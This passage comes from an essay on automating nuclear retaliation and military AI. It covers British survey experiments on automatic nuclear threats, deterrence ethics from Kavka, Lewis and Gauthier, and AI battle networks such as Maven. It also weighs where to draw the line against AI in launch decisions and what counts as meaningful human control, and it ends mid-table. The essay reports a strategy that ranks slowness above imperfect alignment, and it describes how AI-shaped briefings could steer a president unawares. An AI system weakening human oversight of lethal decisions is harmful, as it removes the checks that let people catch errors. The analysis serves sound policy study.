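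Even with submarines, retaliation depends on a commander's willingness to fire. A commander with working missiles and a letter ordering their use might still decide that killing millions of people would achieve nothing. Supporters of automation can argue that an enemy might attack in the hope that the commander would not fire.

The philosopher David Lewis thought such a gamble unlikely. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he argues that a country with a large arsenal does not need to promise useless revenge. It can intend to strike back only where doing so would help, such as by destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired, and even that prospect would terrify the enemy. The enemy also cannot know that an angry leader would stop there. Lewis points out that the United States thought it could deter Stalin with an arsenal that was tiny by the standards of 1984.

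Johnson draws on research into revenge to make a similar point. People often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, so an enemy cannot assume that a leader will calmly weigh the consequences. The prospect of human anger may therefore already provide some of the deterrence that supporters want from a machine. That is hardly a reassuring basis for peace, but it does reduce how much deterrence automation could add.

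The value of automation also depends on how much leaders trust their own forces. McGuire said American officials are generally confident that crews will carry out a president's order, whereas Russian leaders trust theirs less and may have more to gain from an automatic system.

### Experiments on automatic threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. At first Putin only warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. He then threatened to respond to any such action by launching at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Some participants read a version in which Putin kept control of the launch, and others read one in which an AI system would launch automatically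 if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants who were members of parliament read both versions, in random order.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. The table compares the automatic threat with the one that left Putin in control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
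|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for ignoring the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed against 10.9% | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

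The February survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The public still found the automatic threat more believable, but was not clearly more willing to give in to it. The members of parliament were more willing to give in, although they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that these politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought an automatic system would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

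Making an explicit nuclear threat of any kind had a larger and more consistent effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent.

The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. After an explicit threat, whether automatic or not, the public saw Russia as more dangerous, was more willing to increase military spending significantly, and was less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly strengthen these reactions, but it did increase the public's fear of an accident, which could either discourage a government from building such a system or make its threats more frightening.

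A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), describes the effects of automation as "meaningful but modest". The effects may be smaller in practice, because survey participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding in a real crisis.

#### The aggressor's machine

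The experiments tested a threat used to protect an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. The results are therefore only indirect evidence for an American dead hand, and they suggest that an aggressor could benefit from the same technology. Automating retaliation may force an opponent to back down if only one side does it, but if both sides do, the result could be nuclear war.

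A supporter could answer that a machine cannot protect an invading army if it responds only to nuclear explosions on its own country's territory. That is fair, but the enemy would have to trust that nobody had changed the software to respond to other events. A government that felt safe from nuclear attack might also be bolder about invading its neighbours. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build automatic systems, though they think other states may be tempted to. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, so that fewer governments fear losing the ability to retaliate, and wargames to plan how NATO should respond to an automatic threat.

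An automatic system could also encourage the attack it is meant to deter if an enemy believed it could disable the system, for example by hacking it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023), in which military officers, officials and academics from around the world managed a crisis. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack.

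### Making the enemy believe in it

An automatic retaliation system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it, so the machine cannot deter an attack. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would tell the enemy when automatic mode is on, but the enemy would still have to believe the president.

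Schwartz and Horowitz explain why an enemy might not believe that a state has automated its retaliation. Leaders dislike giving up control of important decisions, so the claim may seem doubtful. They could not easily prove it by sharing the system's code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. They would also have a reason to lie, because a successful bluff would provide the benefits of automation without the risk of an accident.

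Schwartz and Horowitz think an automatic threat could work anyway. A leader who announces it stakes their reputation on it, and the enemy's spies may find supporting evidence. The claim may be especially believable from a government that is losing a war or an autocrat who distrusts the army. Even a reasonable chance that the machine exists might make an enemy more cautious.

But if a reasonable chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, the case for building a real machine is weaker. A government could get some of the same deterrence by leaving its enemies unsure whether it had built one. Bluffing is risky, though, because an enemy that discovered the lie would be less likely to believe later threats.

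Even a system kept secret from the enemy might make war less likely by reassuring the leaders who own it. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that Perimeter made Soviet leaders confident that their forces would retaliate even if the leaders themselves died, so they could wait out a first strike. Leaders who do not feel they must fire within minutes have more time to discover that a warning is false. This is one of the best arguments for a system like Perimeter. But submarines, or officers authorized in advance to launch, can offer similar reassurance, and according to Hoffman, Perimeter itself left the final choice to people.

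### How many accidents would cancel the benefit

Supporters could accept every warning about false alarms and still argue that automation prevents more nuclear wars than it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country whose leaders control its weapons has a 0.05 percent chance of suffering a nuclear attack in any year, and that automatic retaliation would cut this to 0.02 percent. That reduction of 0.03 percentage points would prevent one attack every 3,333 years on average. Automation would therefore raise the total risk if it added more than one accidental launch over the same period.

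The limit depends on the assumptions. The last column shows roughly how long engineers would have to run the system without a false launch to be 95 percent confident that it met the limit.

| Yearly chance of attack without automation | With automation | Automation prevents one attack every | Years of faultless running needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.02% | 3,333 years | 10,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.04% | 10,000 years | 30,000 |
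| 0.5% | 0.2% | 333 years | 1,000 |
| 0.03%, after the country improves its submarines | 0.02% | 10,000 years | 30,000 |

The last row shows why the alternatives matter. If better submarines would cut the yearly risk from 0.05 to 0.03 percent without adding accidents, automation should be credited only with any further reduction. It would then take only a third as many accidents for automation to do more harm than good.

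A system that operated only during crises would have a much easier standard to meet. Suppose a country spends one month in every ten years in a severe crisis, and 80 percent of its risk of attack falls in those months. If automation cut the risk during a crisis by the same three-fifths, it would prevent about one attack every 4,167 years. Because it would be on for only one month in 120, it could cause about one accidental launch per 35 years of operation before it raised the total risk. This makes Lowther and McGiffin's plan to use automatic mode only when needed much more attractive than a permanent doomsday machine. However, crises may also produce more false warnings.

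These calculations assume that an accidental launch is exactly as bad as an enemy attack. An accidental launch might do less harm than a planned attack if it involved a single missile, or more if it were a large automatic strike. The calculations also leave out the people a human leader might spare after a real attack.

The largest uncertainty is how much automation would deter attacks. Nobody can observe the attacks that a machine prevented, and the British surveys do not measure deterrence. A government that valued its own citizens' safety above everyone else's might also accept a system that raised the total risk, because foreigners would be the first victims of an accidental launch.

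### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Even if automation prevented more wars than it caused, one could object that it is wrong to threaten millions of innocent people. McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* describes a version of this as probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. According to this objection, deterrence requires intending to do something immoral if the enemy attacks, and that intention is wrong even if nobody ever fires. McMahan rejects this argument but opposes nuclear deterrence for other reasons.

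Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, gives a reason to doubt it. Kavka describes a "Special Deterrent Situation", in which a country correctly and reasonably believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the attack happens.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the attack.
3. The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the attack or less.
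4. If the attack happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Bluffing would not be enough in this situation, because the enemy would probably discover the bluff through leaks or spies. Kavka thinks few real situations meet all four conditions, though nuclear deterrence might.

Retaliation would be wrong by definition in this case. Yet the country seems right to form the intention to retaliate, since doing so will probably save a huge number of lives and the risk of anyone acting on the intention is small. This judgment conflicts with a principle most people accept: "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." Someone who plans to kill a neighbour at the next insult is almost as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. But a country forms a deterrent intention in the hope of never acting on it, and the intention can do good just by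 influencing the enemy.

Kavka argues that a good and rational leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it. Only a less rational or less moral leader can form the intention that would save everyone. The good leader might therefore have a duty to become a worse person, for example by learning to value revenge above innocent lives.

In a 1984 paper, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the conflict. As MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier argued that if having an intention serves your aims best, it is rational to adopt it and then to act on it. On this view, a leader who was right to make the threat would also be right to carry it out after it failed. Lewis answers that making a threat today and killing millions of people tomorrow are different actions, so the first can be right and the second wrong.

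If Gauthier's argument worked, automation would lose much of its purpose, because an enemy could expect a rational leader to retaliate without a machine. But in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier acknowledges significant departures from his earlier work, and MacIntosh notes that the new theory applies to assurances but no longer to threats of retaliation.

### Whether a machine avoids the wrong

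A machine might seem to solve both the moral and the strategic problem. Kavka mentions that a leader unwilling to retaliate could give control to a "retaliation-agent", either a person known to want revenge or a machine programmed to respond. With a machine, the leader would not have to become vengeful, and nobody would have to choose to kill after the attack. Lewis also lists automatic retaliation as one way to deter an enemy without intending to retaliate.

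The legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander used an imaginary machine of this kind to discuss self-defence in *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), arguing that a defender who has warned an attacker in advance does not have to keep the harm proportionate. Nino (1986) suggests that an automatic device might matter because it changes who performs the last voluntary act before the injury. Someone who stabs an attacker about to punch him performs that act himself, but when thieves set off a device that kills them, the act is theirs, so one can say that they caused their own deaths.

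By the same reasoning, leaders who launched a nuclear attack would bring the automatic response on themselves. But most of the people killed by the response would not have ordered the attack or been able to stop it. Lewis called the people living under Soviet rule "our enemy's victims", and a warning to their government would not have given them a chance to avoid the harm. After a false alarm, there would be no attacker to blame, and the last people to have acted voluntarily would be those who built the machine and switched it on.

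People who install automatic retaliation would have done everything needed for the killing except launch the attack that triggers it. Kavka distinguishes accepting a risk of killing someone by accident, as a driver does when speeding to hospital with a sick passenger, from accepting a risk that one will later choose to kill, as a youth does by joining a violent gang. A leader who installs automatic retaliation would not have to make a later choice, but the deaths would not be an accident either, since the machine would be following its instructions. If the retaliation would be wrong, the leader does not avoid that wrong by arranging it in advance.

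That does not prove that installing the machine is wrong. Kavka thinks it can be right to accept a small risk of doing something terrible to prevent a much more likely catastrophe. Someone who agrees could support automatic retaliation if it reduced the total risk and no safer method would work as well. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to arrange the deliberate killing of innocent people would still reject it.

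Supporters of automation see the threat of retaliation as weak if a human leader could still show mercy after it had failed to deter an attack. Lewis, however, doubts that a leader would ever know that retaliation was useless. After an attack, a president would probably not know how much of the country had survived, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether a counterattack would stop the war or make it worse. The right decision might be to surrender, to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles, or to attempt a limited reply. A response chosen in peacetime, soon after an election, could not account for anything the president learned after the war began.

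## Why draw the line at nuclear launch while AI spreads through networked forces

Many people who reject automatic retaliation want AI in almost every other part of the armed forces. In 2019 Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an audience at Georgetown University that they would find "no stronger proponent" of military AI, but he made one exception, for nuclear command and control. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, he answered "No. We do not" after reading Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand.

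Critics can argue that if machines are fit to help find and attack thousands of targets, this exception for one kind of weapon may seem arbitrary. They can also argue that if AI is too dangerous for the launch decision, it may also be too dangerous for the sensors and targeting software that shape the crisis in which a president decides.

### Battle networks and the push for speed

A battle network links sensors, command posts and weapons so that data from any of them can direct the others. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, divides it into four "grids" in *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The sensor grid uses satellites, radars and drones to look for targets. The command grid interprets the data and chooses a response. The effects grid attacks with missiles, jamming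 or cyber weapons, and a fourth grid supplies and repairs the other three.

Thousands of sensors may now watch a single theatre of war, collecting more data than any commander can take in. Work wants software to find patterns in that data, and wants some sensors to recognize targets themselves and send them straight to a weapon. He also expects each side to attack the other's network, so he wants machines that can continue a mission after an enemy cuts their links to headquarters. A squadron of drones could use that ability, and an automatic retaliation system would need it.

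The argument for speed comes from John Boyd, an American military theorist who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. If one side completes the cycle in ten minutes and the other takes thirty, the faster side will have acted three times by the time the slower side acts, so the slower side may be firing at positions its enemy has already left. Work thinks the side that best combines people and machines will keep this advantage throughout a war.

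These ideas grew out of the Third Offset Strategy, which Work led at the Pentagon from 2014. An "offset" is a technological advantage that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. The United States had used nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and later precision weapons and stealth aircraft. China and Russia had since acquired their own precision weapons, so Work looked to AI for a new advantage. He spoke of "injecting AI" into the grid, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*. On the same occasion, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a "fleet of autonomous single things" would fail unless the military linked it to a global network.

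In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, under Shanahan, to apply AI to intelligence such as drone video. It later began a broader plan, joint all-domain command and control (JADC2), to connect the armed services' separate networks. It added "combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, when the plan expanded to include allies.

Maven is now a targeting and planning platform built by Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, though this figure doesn't measure accuracy. At a hearing in Washington the same month, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people could check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military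 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Army is expanding its own command network under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department tells officials to make new commercial AI models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. It also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect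 alignment means that an AI may not do what its users intend. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but the strategy has a classified annex.

#### Pressure from rivals

Much of the case for haste depends on what China and Russia might do. FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute, describes how China uses state-directed projects, competitions and contracts to turn civilian AI into military capability. It thinks the United States might overtake China by learning faster and replacing what doesn't work. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, applied the same reasoning to nuclear communications in 2025. If the military did not consider AI, he said, "then we're going to lose" (quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025)).

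This pressure could lead two governments to stop requiring that people approve every attack, even if both would prefer to keep the requirement, because each fears that the other will drop it first. Officials also have little public evidence about how much restraint their rivals show. In 2019 Shanahan said he did not see the American approach to rigorous testing in Russia or China, but he was not a neutral judge. China has since agreed with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, an agreement that Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call "a valuable first step".

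Speed matters much less for a nuclear launch than for a battle between drones or missile batteries, as long as some submarines stay hidden and can fire later. A government can therefore accept the argument for speed in conventional war and reject it for nuclear retaliation. But AI sensors may help an enemy find the submarines, as McGuire fears. Shanahan warns that if a state could reliably track its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers, the temptation to strike first in a crisis would grow. Progress in conventional sensing could weaken one of the best reasons for leaving the launch decision to people.

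### The nuclear exception

In 2019 Shanahan justified his exception partly by calling nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision", which suggests a permanent rule, and partly by saying that the technology was immature and needed time for testing. By 2025 he no longer suggested that the rule might be temporary. He had also come to see a ban on automated launch as the easier part of the problem, because everyone understands the danger and governments can forbid it fairly simply.

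He worries more about AI outside the formal nuclear system. He lists four concerns: errors that spread between connected systems, AI in conventional sensors and weapons, chatbots that help staff write assessments, and agents that act without supervision. He includes the image-recognition models of Project Maven, which he founded, among the applications that could affect a nuclear decision. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. But he does not want to stop military AI, and he expects it to be useful in areas such as warhead safety, with little risk.

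Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also refuses to give a computer the launch decision. But Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants AI much closer to it. He imagines a war in which American commanders consider destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model of Chinese decision-making might predict the following responses:

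| Chinese response | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how Peters wants commanders to use AI. A commander who sees a 12 percent chance of nuclear war might choose another target. If China used nuclear weapons first, Peters would also have AI compare nuclear strike options to find the one most likely to end the war. He would treat its answer as one input among several, and thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts reactions to strikes better than people do.

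It would be hard to establish that an AI's probability estimates in a nuclear crisis are accurate. One can check a weather forecaster's "12 percent" by counting how often it rained across hundreds of days with that forecast. There is no comparable series of wars between nuclear powers, and Peters himself calls the situations "largely unprecedented". Shanahan considered the language models of 2025, which were weaker than today's, too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions.

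Peters's reasoning also raises the question of why AI should only advise on nuclear launches, if the government should use AI wherever it predicts better than people and a launch decision consists largely of predictions. He says that humans should "never cede such ground", but gives no argument for this. To justify the exception, he needs one of the reasons that its other supporters give, such as responsibility for killing or the danger of an irreversible error.

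### Work's rule and automatic retaliation

Work's later paper, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021), allows only people to begin a sequence of actions that could kill someone. Once they have, a weapon may find, identify and attack targets without further supervision, within limits its commanders have set. The people remain responsible throughout. None of the paper's seven principles mentions nuclear weapons.

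A president who switched on automatic retaliation could claim to satisfy this rule, since Work counts activating an autonomous weapon as a human decision even if the weapon will choose its own targets. One of his examples is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. Once a crew had anchored and activated it, it would listen for a hostile submarine and, in a war, fire a torpedo at it. The crew could not know whether or when a submarine would come, just as the president could not know whether or when a nuclear attack would come.

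Other parts of Work's principles count against automatic retaliation. Whoever authorizes a weapon must know enough about the target and its surroundings, including any civilians there, to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon's actions must also follow directly from "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". A president who sets up automatic retaliation for an attack that may never come has chosen a policy but has not yet made that decision.

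CAPTOR met these conditions more easily because it ignored surface ships and searched where there were no civilians. Work contrasts it with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it, because the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the search area and the length of the flight. An automatic retaliation system might stay on for weeks and hit targets across a whole country.

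But a supporter could reduce both the time and the area. Suppose the president activated the system for six hours during a severe crisis and limited it to missile silos in a remote desert. This would come much closer to meeting Work's conditions, and anyone who still objected would need a reason specific to nuclear weapons.

### Whether the exception is consistent

#### If the reason is scale and irreversibility

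If nuclear launch decisions should be kept from AI because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it, then any other military decision with similar consequences should be kept from AI too.

| Decision given to AI | What a mistake could do | Does the reason apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a warhead falling towards a city | Waste interceptors or destroy a harmless object | Usually not |
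| Destroying a rival's early-warning satellites | Blind a nuclear-armed state and make it expect an attack | Yes |
| Blocking an intruder in one's own computer network | Interrupt one's own services | No |
| Disabling a rival's power grid or nuclear communications | Kill civilians or cause a nuclear crisis | Yes |

Missile defence is the hardest case for people who want humans to make every important decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has argued that AI is necessary for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system, which would put weapons in space. In a podcast quoted by The New American, he said operators might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and might be unable to identify it by eye. He considered an automatic response "low-risk" because it would take place in space. The Pentagon is developing procedures that allow different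 levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

Michael is right that shooting at a missile differs from shooting at a country. Failing to stop a nuclear warhead is also irreversible and could kill a million people, so if people would be too slow to stop it, concern about irreversible harm is a reason to automate. His claim about risk is less convincing for weapons in orbit that attack a rocket soon after takeoff. They might mistake a satellite launch for an attack, as Russian radar operators nearly did with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, and destroying a Russian or Chinese rocket over its own territory could start a war. An automatic defence against warheads already close to their targets is much easier to justify.

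Attacking an early-warning satellite might kill nobody directly, but the state that lost it would be less able to detect incoming missiles and might assume that its enemy was preparing to launch them. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review warned that the United States might answer an attack on its warning systems with nuclear weapons. Anyone who excludes AI from launch decisions because of the scale of harm they could cause should also exclude it from decisions to attack these satellites, even with a conventional missile or a laser.

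Cyber operations need a distinction between defence and attack. In 2019 the Pentagon was already speaking of humans "on the loop", partly because some cyber responses were needed too quickly to wait for a person. That makes sense when software blocks an intruder, but much less when it retaliates by shutting down another country's hospitals or power stations, since the attack may spread further than planned and the supposed culprit may be innocent. Even a reversible attack on a nuclear command system could cause panic before anyone reversed it.

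A large conventional bombing campaign, like the one in Iran that hit 13,000 targets, could kill more people than a small nuclear weapon. However, commanders can stop a campaign after the first day if the software is choosing targets badly. They couldn't do that if they released tens of thousands of lethal drones at once. A consistent supporter of the nuclear exception should be willing to extend it to such an attack.

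#### If the reason is responsibility for killing

If nuclear launch is kept from AI because a person should take responsibility for killing, it is harder to justify letting a machine choose whom to kill with a conventional weapon. The victim's relatives would have just as much reason to ask who made the decision.

Work would answer that the person who activated the weapon made the decision. In one of his examples, a bomb releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each finds its own target within seconds. Supervising each one would take 40 operators, yet the person who chose the group can fairly be held responsible for what happens to it. This is a good defence of a weapon with a narrow purpose, but it does not explain why nuclear weapons need a special rule. Suppose the Navy had put a nuclear warhead on the CAPTOR mine's torpedo. It might kill the same submarine crew,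 and the person who activated the mine would be just as responsible. If arming the mine this way seems much worse, that is because of the possible consequences, since a nuclear explosion at sea could start a nuclear war.

Autonomous conventional weapons may also save lives. Work notes that half the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, whereas guided weapons usually miss by tens of feet or less. He also cites a study of Afghanistan which found that mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, and that human operators made most of the errors. He expects AI to reduce such mistakes, though Israel's reported experience with Lavender shows that fast software can produce many errors of its own. But automating the decision to launch a nuclear missile would not make its warhead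 any more discriminating, so keeping AI out of that decision gives up no comparable benefit.

Some people draw the line elsewhere. The Catholic scholars object to autonomous weapons of every kind, which is consistent but rules out many more systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons", so its line could move as models became more reliable.

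A supporter of the nuclear exception can also hold that responsibility matters in every killing but that safeguards should increase with the number of lives at stake. A company may let a clerk approve a small payment but require a director's signature for a large one, even though someone is responsible for each. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on scale as well as responsibility, and responsibility alone would require a broader exception.

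Drawing the line at nuclear launch is also practical because governments already treat nuclear weapons as different from all others, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Biden and Xi were able to agree on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, when ten years of United Nations talks had produced no treaty on autonomous weapons in general. A rule can be worth having because rivals can recognize and accept it, even if the moral reasons for it apply more widely.

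### How a conventional error could reach a nuclear decision

Keeping AI away from the launch decision is harder because of entanglement, the sharing of sensors, communications or forces between nuclear and conventional missions. The American satellites that watch for a nuclear attack also detected Iraq's conventional Scud missiles in 1991. F-15E fighters and B-52 bombers can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other networks feed into them or could.

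Modernization may create more of these connections. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that the replacement for the ageing nuclear command system has to fit with CJADC2, the plan to connect the conventional networks. Digital equipment should make the system faster and more resilient, but would also expose it to new kinds of cyberattack. Hays insists that the military must not sacrifice the safety and control of nuclear weapons to its other goals.

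The Pentagon's priorities make an indirect route more likely for now. Scharre and Depp report that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and conventional operations. For example, an error in one of those uses might reach a president during a hypothetical conventional war between the United States and China. The example involves the DF-26, a Chinese missile that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

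1. An image-recognition model in the American battle network finds six DF-26 launchers and labels them all as conventional. Two of them have nuclear warheads.
2. Planning software lists the launchers as a threat to American ships and proposes a strike. An officer approves it, along with dozens of others that hour.
3. A prediction model of the kind Peters wants estimates the Chinese response. It takes the label as a fact, so it gives a low chance of nuclear retaliation.
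4. The strike destroys the launchers and a communications post that also served other nuclear units. Chinese leaders cannot tell whether this was a mistake or the beginning of an attempt to disarm them. They move their remaining nuclear missiles out of their bases and prepare them for launch.
5. American satellites detect the movement, and analysts correctly report that China is preparing nuclear weapons. The president must decide whether to attack them before they can be fired.

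Humans approved the strike and would make any nuclear decision on both sides, and none of this requires AI in the nuclear command system. Checking satellite data against radar would not help, because the Chinese preparations are real. The president would need to know that a wrong label led to them, and possibly nobody in the briefing would know that. Shanahan worries about leaders in this position, who don't know that AI has shaped what they are told.

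No known crisis has followed this path, and several things would have to go wrong together. But a rare error can become likely over a large campaign. Suppose each target had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a nuclear system that software had mistaken for a conventional one, and that these errors were independent. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, the chance of hitting at least one such system would be 1 − 0.9999¹³⁰⁰⁰, or about 73 percent.

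People make such mistakes without AI. In 1999, according to the American account, officials marked the wrong building in Belgrade and an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy. Software that compared each target with a list of known nuclear units might prevent some errors. But a flaw in a widely used model can recur wherever the military uses that model, whereas an analyst who misreads a photograph makes one mistake. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This probably makes the work much easier, but it also leaves fewer separate systems whose results could reveal an error.

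### Three places for the line

Supporters of a nuclear exception disagree about how much it should cover. Some would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, while others would let it support decisions. The least restrictive rule would require only that a person perform the final step.

| Rule | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear command | AI in warning, planning, communications and launch | AI in conventional forces and ordinary intelligence |
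| Decision support only | Any system that settles whether to launch | AI that sorts warnings, drafts options or predicts reactions |
| A human at the final step | A launch with no human action | AI that chooses, if a person then presses the button |

A complete ban would protect best against errors inside the nuclear system, and it comes closest to what Maness wants and what Shanahan seemed to favour in 2019. But missile warning already depends on rule-based AI programs, so a government would have to remove them or define AI in a way that excludes them. It would also lose the AI that, according to Scharre and Depp, helps defend nuclear networks against hackers. And a ban would not have prevented the mistake about the DF-26 launchers, which began outside nuclear command.

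Limiting AI to decision support would keep most of these benefits. For example, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in 2024 that if a president asked him for a new option, he would rather provide it in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. AI could save that time without choosing the option, although a leader with more time might not need the faster answer.

Some uses of AI neither support the launch decision nor make it. Neuman wants AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces, because no human operator could tell which of many signals an enemy had compromised. This software would act after the president had decided, and it could delay or lose an order, which would be serious, but it could not create one if crews still checked the codes. A sensible version of the rule would therefore let software transmit launch orders but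 not originate them.

Requiring a human only at the final step is the weakest of the three rules. It would permit a system in which an officer must press a button whenever a program displays an instruction, so it would not protect the independent check or the personal responsibility that people want from a human decision. According to TWZ's summary, American officers want people "in or at least on the loop", and a person who is only "on the loop" would not even have to press the button. However, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force official for nuclear policy, told the same audience that the president would always decide.

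The best place to draw the line is between advising on a launch and deciding to launch, because the main arguments against delegation are about the decision. But AI used for decision support can still influence that decision indirectly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that a rule about human control is not enough once AI shapes intelligence, targeting and warning. It proposes regular independent reviews that look for ways AI could contribute to an accidental or unauthorized launch. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

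In the DF-26 example, one such safeguard would be a rule barring commanders from striking a launcher that could be nuclear until an analyst has checked the label against other intelligence. Software could also mark the label as uncertain in everything it sent to the prediction model and the president's advisers. Both measures would take time, and the launchers might be firing at American ships while the analyst worked. A commander under attack would have a strong reason to skip the check, and further reason under the Pentagon's strategy, which ranks slowness as a greater risk than imperfect AI.

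## When the human decision is a real one

If software has interpreted a warning, predicted the enemy's next move and ranked the possible responses, a president with a few minutes and no other information may do little more than approve the top option. Critics can argue that the software has then made the decision, even though it could not launch anything, and that a rule requiring a human decision is meaningless.

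But a person who always agrees with software can still be exercising judgment, if they would reject a wrong recommendation. A doctor might accept a scanner's diagnosis every day for a year because the scanner was always right, though she would have noticed a mistake. Similarly, a president who would reject a bad recommendation to strike adds a check that a president who would approve a strike on any evidence does not, even if both respond identically to every good recommendation.

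### Conditions for meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of meaningful human control in 2018. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), their account has two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, a system made up of people and software must respond to the relevant moral reasons. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand its capabilities and possible effects. Without such a person, the system is not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it is (quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, 2025).

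*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes two refinements. The first distinguishes a person's immediate intentions, such as braking now, from the aims behind them, because a system can carry out an intention without achieving its aim. The second requires a system to respond to good reasons, not just to whatever moves its user. The table applies both to a president reading an AI-written briefing.

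| Condition | What would meet it | How the briefing could fail |
|---|---|---|
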